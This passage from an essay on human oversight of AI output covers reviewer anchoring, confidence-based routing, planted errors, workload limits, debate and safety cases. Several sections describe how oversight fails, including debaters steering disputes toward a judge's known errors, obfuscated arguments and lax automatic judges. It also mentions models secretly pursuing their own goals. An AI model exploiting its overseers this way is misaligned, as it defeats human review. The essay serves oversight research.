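Much of the improvement came from fewer false alarms. Reviewers caught only one more of the most serious defects, nine of 11 instead of eight, so the trial provides little evidence that the assistant would prevent more of the worst judgments.

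Worledge and colleagues also measured over-reliance by counting cases in which assisted students accepted a wrong recommendation from the assistant but unassisted students got the answer right. They found a few such cases for most requirements. Assisted students caught most of the assistant's mistakes, and they gained more from its correct recommendations than they lost from its errors. But the assistant alone was right about 93% of the time, so the students raised accuracy by only about one percentage point, which could be due to chance.

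The unassisted students did much better than the court. They rejected eight of the 11 cases that should have failed, while the court had rejected none of six. They had more time and knew they were in a study. The website also gave both groups of students an explicit checklist, which the court's standard procedure lacks. A court could introduce a checklist without AI.

The assistant's performance under a four-minute limit is uncertain. Unassisted reviewers might run out of time, which would make the assistant more valuable, but assisted reviewers might stop opening the cited pages and accept whatever it recommended. The trial lasted one four-hour session, too short to show whether trust in the assistant would grow over months, and the researchers plan a year-long study at the court. Someone must also update the software whenever the court changes its criteria, and several judges are already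 considering a stricter reading of the hearsay rules.

### Better detection or anchoring

The court researchers had an answer key, and without one it is hard to tell whether AI help makes reviewers more accurate or just changes their minds. Agarwaal, Perla and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide*, describe this problem in the review of AI-generated video advertisements at their company, Anoki. Software checks each scene of a 15-second advertisement against the product's catalogue photos and flags possible faults, such as an extra pocket on a pair of trousers. Reviewers must accept or reject each finding, and accepting one copies it into their answer.

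With the findings on screen, a majority of reviewers marked the product wrong in 58% of scenes. Two reviewers who later saw the same 60 advertisements without the findings marked it wrong in an average of 26% of scenes. One of them had reviewed the advertisements both ways, two weeks apart, and marked it wrong in 57% of scenes with the findings and 19% without.

The findings may have helped reviewers see real faults, but they may also have anchored reviewers, pulling their judgement towards what was suggested. Reviewers rejected 153 of 187 findings about mispronounced words, so they didn't accept everything. But they accepted 75% of the findings about the product, and only 46% of such findings were right on a separate set of 120 scenes that people had labelled without seeing the findings.

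That comparison doesn't prove anchoring, because flags are right more often when faults are more common. Judging by the labelled scenes, the software flags about 90% of faulty scenes and a third of sound ones. It flagged 70% of the scenes in the reviewed advertisements. If it performed the same way there, about 65% of the scenes were faulty, and the reviewers who saw its findings were closer to the truth. But if it flagged 60% of the sound scenes there, only about a third of the scenes were faulty, which is closer to what people marked without help. Agarwaal and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell how many of the additional marks were right. Independent labels for the same scenes would settle the question.

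Extra time doesn't explain the difference. The median review took 4.1 minutes with the findings and 2.9 without, but even the unaided reviews that took at least 4.1 minutes marked only 35% of scenes. Attention may explain some of it. Without the findings, the reviewer who worked both ways marked 25% of scenes in the first 20 advertisements and 12% in the last 20, and the median review time fell from 4.4 minutes to 1.5. The same reviewer's marks showed no such decline with the findings. The findings may have kept the reviewer alert, or the reviewer may have kept accepting them.

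Anchoring would be expensive for the company. Under its rules, a product fault in any scene leads to rejection of the whole advertisement unless a person overrules the verdict. The majority's marks would have led to the rejection of 117 of 120 advertisements. If many of those marks were mistaken, the company would be discarding usable work and paying for longer reviews.

Showing people the evidence without the AI's verdict can reduce anchoring. Jain and colleagues tested nine forms of AI help on people fact-checking sentences for which the AI had low confidence. Search results and selected quotations raised their accuracy from 69.3% to 73.3%. When the AI was wrong, people who saw only this evidence were right 64.0% of the time, about the same as without help.

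Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict made people more accurate when the AI was right, but significantly less accurate than unaided raters when it was wrong. Overall, their accuracy didn't measurably improve. Showing two AI arguments for opposite verdicts, a simple form of debate, didn't measurably help or harm.

The court assistant showed its verdict and still made people more accurate, but it was right about 93% of the time, compared with about 60% for the AI on these difficult sentences. A date in a court file is also quicker to confirm than a disputed fact on the web. Hiding the verdict therefore probably helps most when the AI is often wrong and checking takes effort.

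Help that works at first may stop working. In a later round, Jain and colleagues found that unaided raters' accuracy on the full set of sentences had risen to 82.7%, from 75.1% in the first round. Showing raters the evidence no longer helped, and showing them the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate than when they worked alone. The researchers attribute the improvement to practice, but extra time may explain part of it, since raters took 4.6 minutes per sentence on average across the later experiments, nearly twice as long as in the first round. None of these experiments tested the evidence-only version under a tight time limit.

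### Sending people the cases where they add most

People can spend more time on each case if they review fewer of them. Jain and colleagues ran their AI 50 times on each sentence, took the most common verdict, and measured the AI's confidence as the share of usable runs that agreed with it. When confidence was 62% or lower, people decided instead. They received 280 of the 1,918 sentences. On these, the AI was right 60.5% of the time, and the human raters' majority verdict was right 71.3% of the time.

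| Who decided | Accuracy on all 1,918 sentences |
|---|---|
| Human raters, by majority | 80.6% |
| AI | 87.7% |
| AI, with human raters deciding the uncertain sentences | 89.3% |
| The same, with human raters shown evidence | 91.3% |

The human raters were less accurate than the AI overall, but they improved the combined result because the AI's confidence showed which sentences the humans were better at judging. This doesn't work if people and the AI fail on the same cases, as the pathologists and their software tended to.

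The 280 sentences received an average of 5.5 ratings each, or about 1,540 in total. Rating them without the evidence corrected about 30 more errors than it introduced. At the first round's average speed, that is roughly two hours of human work for each additional correct answer. That much work could be worthwhile for medical advice but not for most chatbot answers.

The AI got about 236 sentences wrong. People never saw more than half of these errors (about 125) because the AI was confident about them. Even perfect reviewers could therefore have raised overall accuracy to only about 93.5%.

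How much review an AI system needs depends on how well its confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. *READY or Not* compares 16 AI systems on 750 audit questions about patients' records, such as whether someone developed a kidney injury after a scan. On the half of the data used to set the review rules, GPT-5.4 was right in 72.8% of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in 72.5%. On the other half, the researchers tested whether each system could reliably reach 76% accuracy if humans reviewed its less confident answers. To meet this target, humans had to review 39.2% of cases for GPT-5.4 but only 29.6% for Sonnet 5.

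The reliability of the whole arrangement is

(share accepted without review × accuracy of those answers) + (share reviewed × accuracy after review).

For Sonnet 5, about 84% of the answers accepted without review were right, so its estimated reliability was 0.704 × 0.84 + 0.296 × 0.90, or about 86%. For GPT-5.4, about 78% of the accepted answers were right, and its estimated reliability was 83%. Both estimates exceed 76% because the researchers left a safety margin and confidence scores allow only certain cut-off points. Both systems passed the same test, but Sonnet 5 needed less review and was slightly more reliable.

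The researchers assumed that reviewers would reach the right answer 90% of the time; no clinicians reviewed cases in this study. When the researchers assumed 80% instead, 41.6% of Sonnet 5's cases and 68.8% of GPT-5.4's needed review. With the original cut-offs, reviewers would need to be right 67.7% of the time for Sonnet 5 to pass and 80.5% of the time for GPT-5.4 to pass.

Assuming that reviewers are equally accurate on every set of cases is probably too generous, because the cases sent to them are harder than average. In the fact-checking experiment, the raters' majority verdict was right on 80.6% of all sentences but only 71.3% of those on which the AI had low confidence. *READY or Not* acknowledges that reviewers' success may depend on which cases they receive. It may also depend on how many cases they receive, if reviewers tire as they do in Turan's simulation. A hospital adopting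 such a system would need to measure its own clinicians' accuracy on the cases it planned to send them.

### Planting errors

Planting known errors is meant to counter the low-prevalence effect by making errors seem more common. It also shows how many each reviewer catches.

In four experiments reported in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, students searched displays of letters for rare targets, such as a T among Ls. The researchers planted extra displays that always contained a target, and usually revealed the target after the student answered. In the last experiment, the planted displays raised the share of real targets that students found from 68.7% to 74.4%, while false alarms stayed below 2%. Students who received no feedback on the planted displays also improved, which suggests that most of the benefit came from expecting more targets.

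The benefit did not extend to unfamiliar errors. Students searching for both Ts and Os got no better at finding one letter when the planted displays contained only the other. Eye tracking in a further experiment showed that students looked earlier at shapes resembling the target planted most often, but there was no sign that they inspected more of the display. If text reviewers respond the same way, planting false dates would help them find false dates but not missing warnings.

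Planted items also take time. In the last experiment, students saw 50 planted displays for every 150 real ones, which increased their workload by a third. With 30 real targets among the 150, the improvement meant that they found fewer than two more targets.

In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, Chen and Howe (2016) tested whether planting targets in images is a better use of time than adding a second reader. In one arrangement, two people searched every image and a third settled disagreements. In the other, one person searched each image and spent the time saved on planted targets, which raised the share of images with a target from 4% to 44%. Other people then reviewed the results. The volunteers were not radiologists, and they searched for letters in one experiment and blurred discs resembling tumours in another.

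Planted targets raised both the catch rate and the false alarm rate. The volunteers became more willing to report a target, but there was no convincing evidence that they got better at recognising one. Chen and Howe therefore advised against a clinical trial. But each experiment began with only 14 observers, so Chen and Howe could easily have missed a modest benefit. They also cite two studies in which bursts of frequent targets made cytologists, who examine cells for disease, and baggage screeners better at telling targets from harmless items.

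These results are compatible, because planting targets can help someone who would otherwise search alone even if it is no better than adding a second reviewer. Planting targets is also more attractive when a missed error is much worse than a false alarm, because then it is useful even if it only makes reviewers more willing to report errors.

Airports have used planted threats for years. Software projects a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb onto the image of a passenger's bag. The screener learns afterwards whether they caught it. Many countries require the system, according to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022). Under EU rules, screeners at many airports must retrain and pass a test before they return to work if their catch rate falls below a minimum.

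Evidence about its effect on security is weaker. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites research in which detection improved at airports that adopted the system compared with those that didn't. But the airports may have differed in other ways, such as training or equipment, and screeners may not catch real threats at the same rate as planted ones.

At the airport that Riz à Porta and colleagues studied, screeners caught 88% of planted threat images. Professional screeners who rated a sample of these images judged that 34% had a visible flaw or an implausible scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. They found such problems in 65% of images where the threat appeared among loose items in a tray, but in only 8% of those where it appeared in a bag. Unrealistic images can inflate the catch rate if screeners learn to recognize signs that an image is fake instead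 of recognizing the weapon.

An organisation that plants errors in AI output would face the same difficulty. The planted errors should resemble the system's real ones and change as the system improves. The organisation also has to remove every planted error, including any the reviewer approves, before anyone uses the output.

Measuring a reviewer with planted errors still takes far less work than waiting for real ones. If a reviewer catches 70% of errors, a test with 50 planted errors would estimate that rate to within about 13 percentage points, with 95% confidence. If only 1% of items were wrong, the reviewer would have to work through about 5,000 items to encounter 50 real errors, and somebody else would have to identify those errors.

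### Limiting the workload

American laboratories have a legal limit on how fast staff may review cervical screening samples. *Informatics applied to cytology* explains that cytotechnologists, the specialists who look for abnormal cells, may examine no more than 100 slides in eight hours, or 12.5 an hour, and must record the number of slides they examine and the hours they spend. At the maximum rate, they have an average of 4.8 minutes per slide. The EU's AI Act doesn't set a numerical limit of this kind.

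It is unclear how much the limit has reduced missed abnormalities. It should prevent the most extreme haste, and the hourly limit stops anyone from rushing through most of the day's slides in the morning. But it can't make people use the time it leaves them. The unaided reviewer of advertisements sped up even without a quota, and the crowd workers in Parrish and colleagues' pilots were no more accurate with 120 seconds than with 60. Employers may also start to treat the maximum as a target.

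The best workload limit changes when software does part of the work. In cervical screening, staff can examine less of each slide if a computer has already picked out the areas that matter. *Informatics applied to cytology* reports that laboratories generally accept higher counts for slides screened this way, although staff need time to learn the technology. *Digital Imaging in Cytopathology* notes that computer-assisted screening gives staff more cases to review and therefore calls for new limits.

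If AI takes over the easy cases, as on social media, a caseload limit set for the old mix of cases may be too high. A limit based on minutes would adapt better than one based on items, but it is harder to enforce because a reviewer can keep a case open without reading it.

A lower limit would require more staff, but perhaps fewer than it first appears. If the Los Angeles court allowed 14.1 minutes per case instead of four, one person could review about 34 cases in an eight-hour day instead of 120. For 30,000 requests a year, the work would increase from 2,000 hours to 7,050. If each person works 1,800 hours a year, the court would need about three more full-time reviewers. This assumes that court staff with more time would be as thorough as the researchers' annotators, who also had detailed written guidelines for each requirement.

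## Arguments for assuming the expert and for assuming the operator

If a court gave its reviewers 14 minutes for each case instead of four, busy operators would become a little more like expert evaluators. But the people who design oversight methods seldom decide the staffing, so they have to assume a certain kind of reviewer, and they disagree about which.

### Starting with good judges

*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) makes an early case for assuming an expert. It describes debate as an amplifier. A strong judge can follow arguments they could not have devised and will notice when one side contradicts itself, while a weak judge who accepts anything that fits a bias rewards debaters for exploiting it. If this is right, debate works only above some threshold of judging ability, so a version that fails with good judges will also fail with worse ones.

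Irving and Askell hope to find or train "superjudges", modeled on the "superforecasters" in Philip Tetlock's Good Judgment Project, amateurs who predicted world events better than many professionals. Most social science tries to understand people in everyday life, but a developer collecting verdicts can train the judges and remove those who still do badly.

They concede that the threshold is only an intuition, and that even strong judges might fall short on many questions. The argument also depends on what "fail" means. A method that can't bring experts up to the accuracy a developer needs is very unlikely to do so for novices, but one that merely adds nothing for experts may still help novices, who have more room to improve. In customer service, suggested replies helped the least skilled agents most and had no measurable effect on the most skilled, so a trial limited to the best staff would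 have missed the benefit.

Scale is another problem. Irving and Askell can't rule out needing millions to tens of millions of short interactions with people. For a trial debate, they wanted judging to take no more than 15 to 20 minutes. A million judgements at 15 minutes each would take 250,000 hours, or a year's work for about 140 people. A large AI company could probably find and train 140 good judges. For 30 million judgements it would need more than 4,000, and would have to be less selective.

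### Better judgement for each hour

Buck Shlegeris, who co-wrote the paper on iterated amplification, thinks that discussions of oversight focus too much on work that nobody could understand. In *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem* (2024), he treats as more central the case of an AI system whose actions people could understand but don't have time to check. On this view, an oversight method should get better judgements from the same amount of human time.

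A developer has to set a review budget for each action, and that budget determines how subtle a problem the reviewer can find. Nobody will spend a whole project's budget checking one action. Shlegeris also expects much of the danger to come from early powerful systems that aren't much smarter than people. Someone with enough time would probably recognise these systems' harmful actions, but a reviewer with a practical budget could easily miss them.

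Shlegeris distinguishes two ways oversight of a given quality can fall short. People may produce too few judgements, or produce them too late. Suppose a proper check takes 20 minutes. A developer who needs 3,000 checks a week can hire 25 full-time reviewers, but an AI agent waiting for permission will wait at least 20 minutes however many reviewers there are. Late judgements also make it harder to keep training a system while it is in use.

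This distinction may explain part of the disagreement about whether to assume an expert or an operator. Someone who collects verdicts for training mainly worries about having too few, and can wait for a careful judge. An emergency dispatcher has to act quickly, so a method that needs 20 minutes is useless to them even if it is cheap.

Irving, one of the inventors of debate, endorsed the quantitative view in a comment on the post and cited a paper that treats debate purely in those terms. He also linked to work on obfuscated arguments, where "non-quantitative aspects" matter again. As Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) explain in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, an obfuscated argument contains a flaw that would take more computation to find than either debater can manage. The honest side can't tell the judge where to look, so giving the judge an extra hour would help little.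 Buhl and colleagues hope that a newer form of debate will make such arguments a losing strategy. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, lists that form as untested and calls for experiments with people.

### A few careful labels or many quick ones

Shlegeris suggests that if powerful models learn from fewer examples than current ones do, developers may do best to collect far fewer labels (review outputs such as ratings or verdicts) and spend much more on each. This would strengthen the case for assuming an expert.

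Mallen and Belrose (2024), in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, measured the trade-off by training Llama-3 8B on two-answer versions of standard language tasks. They priced correct labels at $1 each and less reliable labels from a much smaller model at 10 cents each. They trained Llama-3 8B on the cheap labels first, then on the correct ones.

| Budget | Best share of cheap labels | Accuracy |
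|---|---|---|
| $65 | All | 70% |
| $257 | 90% | 77% |
| $1,025 | 30% | 82% |
| $4,097 | None | 87% |

With a $65 budget, buying only cheap labels worked best, because 65 good ones were too few to learn from. With $257, the best mix was nine cheap labels for every good one, which put about half the money into good labels. With enough money for 4,000 good labels, cheap ones were no longer worth buying.

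Larger models needed fewer labels. On a set of multiple-choice exam questions, even 1,024 good labels did not reliably bring out the 8-billion-parameter model's knowledge, but 256 brought out most of a 70-billion-parameter model's knowledge. GPT-4o-mini reached 92% with ten labels.

These results favour a small expert team, with two reservations. The models probably knew much of the material already, so a few labels may have been enough to show them what the task was. Teaching a model something it doesn't know could take many more. The cheap labels also came from an AI model. Hurried people may be more likely to make the same mistakes as one another, and extra labels don't remove shared mistakes.

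Label quality can matter even when the number of labels stays the same. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) trained two copies of a model on the same clinical task, one with the original labels and one with corrected labels. On 50 physician-labelled test cases, the copy trained on corrected labels averaged 51.9% late in training, compared with 38.4% for the copy trained on the original labels.

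Software can also reduce the number of human labels needed, though estimates of the reduction vary widely. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) used 500 human labels to train an automatic labeller. Training on the labeller's output worked about as well as training directly on somewhere between 1,000 and 2,500 human labels, or two to five times as many.

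*Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels* (2025) describes a much larger saving at Google. A language model labels a large pool of examples, software finds those where the categories overlap, and experts label only these. This cut the training data by a factor of up to 10,000 without making the model worse. The technology site KOCPC reports that the experts' labels beat those of crowd workers only if the experts agreed very closely. Google's threshold was a kappa above 0.8, where kappa measures agreement beyond chance and 1 is perfect. Developers can't take such agreement for granted, since ten domain experts applying a fixed rubric in *RECITE* (2026) had agreement ranging from 0.53 to 0.82 on a similar measure.

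UK AISI still lists as an open question whether giving raters more time would help or hurt training, since they would produce fewer ratings. It adds that an ideal rater would decide very easy and very hard cases quickly, because extra thought is wasted on the easy ones and may achieve little on the hardest.

### Software that copies the experts

A developer with enough expert judgements can use them to train an automatic evaluator, which then handles the large number of cases. Buhl and colleagues build this into a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting, for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. A model that simulates human judges decides debates about the agent's answers and actions, both in training and in use. Buhl and colleagues are concerned with systematic rather than random errors by the human judges, and expect good human judgement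 to be among the hardest things to obtain.

*Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) supports relying on experts. It reports that automatic evaluators often already outperform non-expert raters, so only the best annotations can improve them. Software can also filter out careless raters. *REALM* (2026) describes a training method that estimates each annotator's reliability, and the method gave near-random annotators no weight.

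Automatic evaluators agree most closely with experts when the criteria are specific. In *MKA* (2026), three experts graded AI work on 50 professional tasks, marking each criterion as pass or fail. The automatic grader differed from their majority verdict on 3.8% of criteria.

Judging which of two pieces of work is better is harder. In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) had professionals compare finished work from 44 occupations, such as reports and spreadsheets. Although each comparison took over an hour, two experts agreed only 71% of the time, and an automatic grader agreed with the experts 66% of the time. If one piece in each pair really was better and everyone's mistakes were independent, the experts would have picked it about 82% of the time and the grader about 75%, a larger gap than the five points in agreement. Patwardhan and colleagues don't consider the grader a full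 substitute for experts.

An automatic evaluator, like an inattentive human reviewer, can also approve almost everything. *OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)* (2026) describes a panel of three AI judges that accepted a test question only if all three approved it. One judge approved 99% of the questions, another 92% and the third 36%, so in practice the third judge decided almost alone. The researchers then tested ten candidate judges on questions with planted defects and kept one that passed. Someone therefore still has to measure how many defects an evaluator catches, even when software replaces human reviewers.

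### Errors that specialists see, and errors they share

Non-specialists can't spot some errors, however much time they have. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes tasks that an expert can supervise easily but a non-expert can't. This is a good reason to require expertise, but not to assume the evaluator has plenty of time, since many specialists also work under a quota.

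The same paper mainly argues that expertise has limits too. It concerns a plan to have AI agents do alignment research, the work of making AI systems behave as people intend. The agents would help estimate whether the next, more capable system is secretly pursuing its own goals. People would have to judge many "fuzzy" questions, which have no clear criteria and on which reasonable experts may disagree. One example is how much an experiment on a deliberately flawed model reveals about the next real model.

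Methods such as debate split a hard question into parts and assume that one person can judge each part correctly. Some parts would still be fuzzy questions of this kind. Bowkis and colleagues think splitting is useful if the parts are easier to judge than the whole, but nobody knows how often that is true in alignment research. They expect selecting and training judges, or organising structured discussions between them, to help, but probably not enough.

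Experts can also agree and be wrong. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed in the luminiferous aether, a medium that supposedly carried light, and their mistake was not due to a lack of time. They changed their minds only after new experiments and a new theory. Bowkis and colleagues warn that alignment researchers might not get a second chance, because an error could lead them to release a dangerous system before they noticed the error.

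Combining evidence is also difficult, because a reviewer could check every study perfectly and still misjudge how much the studies prove together. Suppose ten studies suggest that a system is safe, and each has a one-in-ten chance of being misleading. If their faults are unrelated, the chance that all ten are misleading is one in ten billion. If they all rest on the same doubtful assumption, that chance could be as high as one in ten.

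Everyday expert disagreement has causes that are easier to fix, at least in part. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians on whether AI answers to health questions met set criteria. The physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases. Dropping the votes of seven unusual graders lowered this rate by only 0.06 percentage points, so stricter selection of graders would have achieved little. The odds of disagreement were about two and a half times as high for questions that lacked context or were ambiguously worded as for clear questions, while genuine medical uncertainty made no difference.

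Supplying the missing information might therefore settle disputes that choosing physicians more carefully would not. But missing context and ambiguous wording explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, and most of the variation remains unexplained. The analysis also didn't examine how long the physicians took, so it doesn't rule out that some disagreed because they were rushed.

### Designing for whoever is on duty

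One argument for assuming the operator's level of competence is that whoever is on duty has to deal with a deployed system's errors. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticizes safety cases for AI alignment because they rarely consider harm over a system's whole life, which safety engineers in other industries do consider. By that standard, a safety case that relies on a rested and well-trained judge should also cover a tired operator at the end of a night shift.

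Buhl and colleagues partly address this problem with a safety case in which simulated judges check every answer, so safety doesn't depend on how alert a particular employee is. But the argument applies only where a few mistakes can't do much damage. It would not cover an emergency line, where one missed cardiac arrest can be fatal.

Another argument for assuming the operator is that results from ideal judges may not transfer. *Confirmation bias* (2026) reanalysed earlier work in which simple oversight methods had seemed effective. It found that the human judges probably did well partly because they knew things the models didn't, an advantage that shrinks as models improve.

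Irving (2025) points out in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* that a judge who is reliable on ordinary questions may still fail on the questions that a debate produces. A judge who is right about 99% of 100,000 ordinary questions is wrong about 1,000 of them. If skilled debaters steer their disputes towards those 1,000, the judge could be wrong nearly every time. The 99% score would be accurate but would provide almost no evidence of safety.

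Irving proposes letting the debater who attacks a claim overrule the human's answers to a small share of questions, written *ε*. The other side can then win only with an argument that would survive that many human errors. Wei Dai, a commenter, asked how to measure *ε* on questions without an answer key. One reply was that larger teams with more expertise and more time can sometimes supply better answers. A developer could then use expert evaluators to measure other people's errors, even if the experts are too expensive for daily reviewing.

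### Experts with an operator's workload

Advocates of assuming the operator also argue that organisations use any time saved to increase the volume of work. Tate and Yang describe this in *‘Like drinking from a firehose’*, a comment piece based on an industry panel in New Zealand and conversations with organisations. A senior manager at a multinational told them the company aimed to cut its engineering team to a quarter of its size within 18 months and needed AI tools to do it.

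In these organisations, the overloaded reviewers are the subject experts. Colleagues who know how to prompt an AI tool, but may know little about the subject, can produce a plausible 50-page report in 15 to 30 minutes. An expert then spends hours correcting and rewriting it. The writer used to do about 80% of the work and the reviewer about 20%, but Tate and Yang say these shares have reversed. If a report takes half an hour to generate and four hours to review, one person producing reports all day would keep eight experts busy.

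Some experts cope by letting problems pass. Tate and Yang also found burnout and high turnover, and warn that junior staff who trust AI more readily may replace the experts who resign. Their account is anecdotal and contains no error rates, but it describes a real case of specialists working as busy operators. Hiring more knowledgeable reviewers won't help much if managers respond by sending them more reports.

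Organisations don't have to use the time they save in this way. Tate and Yang want them to budget for careful review, and the Swedish screening programme reduced reading work without missing more cancers. But a researcher designing a method can't assume that every employer will be so careful. AI safety researchers may face the same pressure, since Bowkis and colleagues expect them to have to review large quantities of AI-written research quickly.

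### Accuracy at several levels of time and skill

Researchers could test a method with reviewers at several levels of available time and skill, and publish all the results, instead of choosing one kind of reviewer. An employer could then look up the results for reviewers like its own. The figures below are invented.

| Reviewer and time for each item | Accuracy unaided | With selected quotations | With a debate |
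|---|---|---|---|
| Generalist, 1 minute | 55% | 65% | 55% |
| Generalist, 15 minutes | 65% | 70% | 80% |
| Specialist, 1 minute | 70% | 80% | 70% |
| Specialist, 15 minutes | 85% | 87% | 93% |

The results of a study that allowed everyone 15 minutes would favor debate, but a hospital whose staff have one minute would do better with quotations, whether or not the staff are specialists.

Such an experiment would be affordable. To tell accuracies of 80% and 87% apart reliably, researchers would need about 440 judgements for each of the 12 combinations if the judgements were independent, or about 5,300 judgements and 700 hours of reviewing in total. Khan and colleagues' debate study was larger. The results would become outdated as AI models improved, and a one-minute limit in a laboratory doesn't reproduce conditions at the end of a long shift. For fuzzy questions without an agreed answer, researchers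 could report only how often reviewers agreed, which would not reveal an error they all shared.

Nobody appears to publish this kind of table for an oversight method, although Shlegeris called in 2024 for research on how the quality of human oversight changes with the resources spent on it. Parrish and colleagues' pilots compared three time limits, but not different levels of skill. *READY or Not* varied reviewers' accuracy, but only as an assumption in a calculation. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* estimates how likely oversight is to succeed at different levels of overseer ability, but its overseers are AI systems. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* proposes a common way to compare methods because earlier experiments, especially those on debate, don't generalise to other methods.

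*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) is the closest thing to a reporting rule. It is a standard for reporting tests of whether AI models could help people make chemical or biological weapons. Under this standard, developers should report how many people graded the answers, what qualified them, how the developer recruited them and how much they agreed. If an automatic grader was used, developers should report whether anyone compared its grades with people's. A similar standard for oversight methods could also require developers to report the time spent on each item and the accuracy at two or three time limits.
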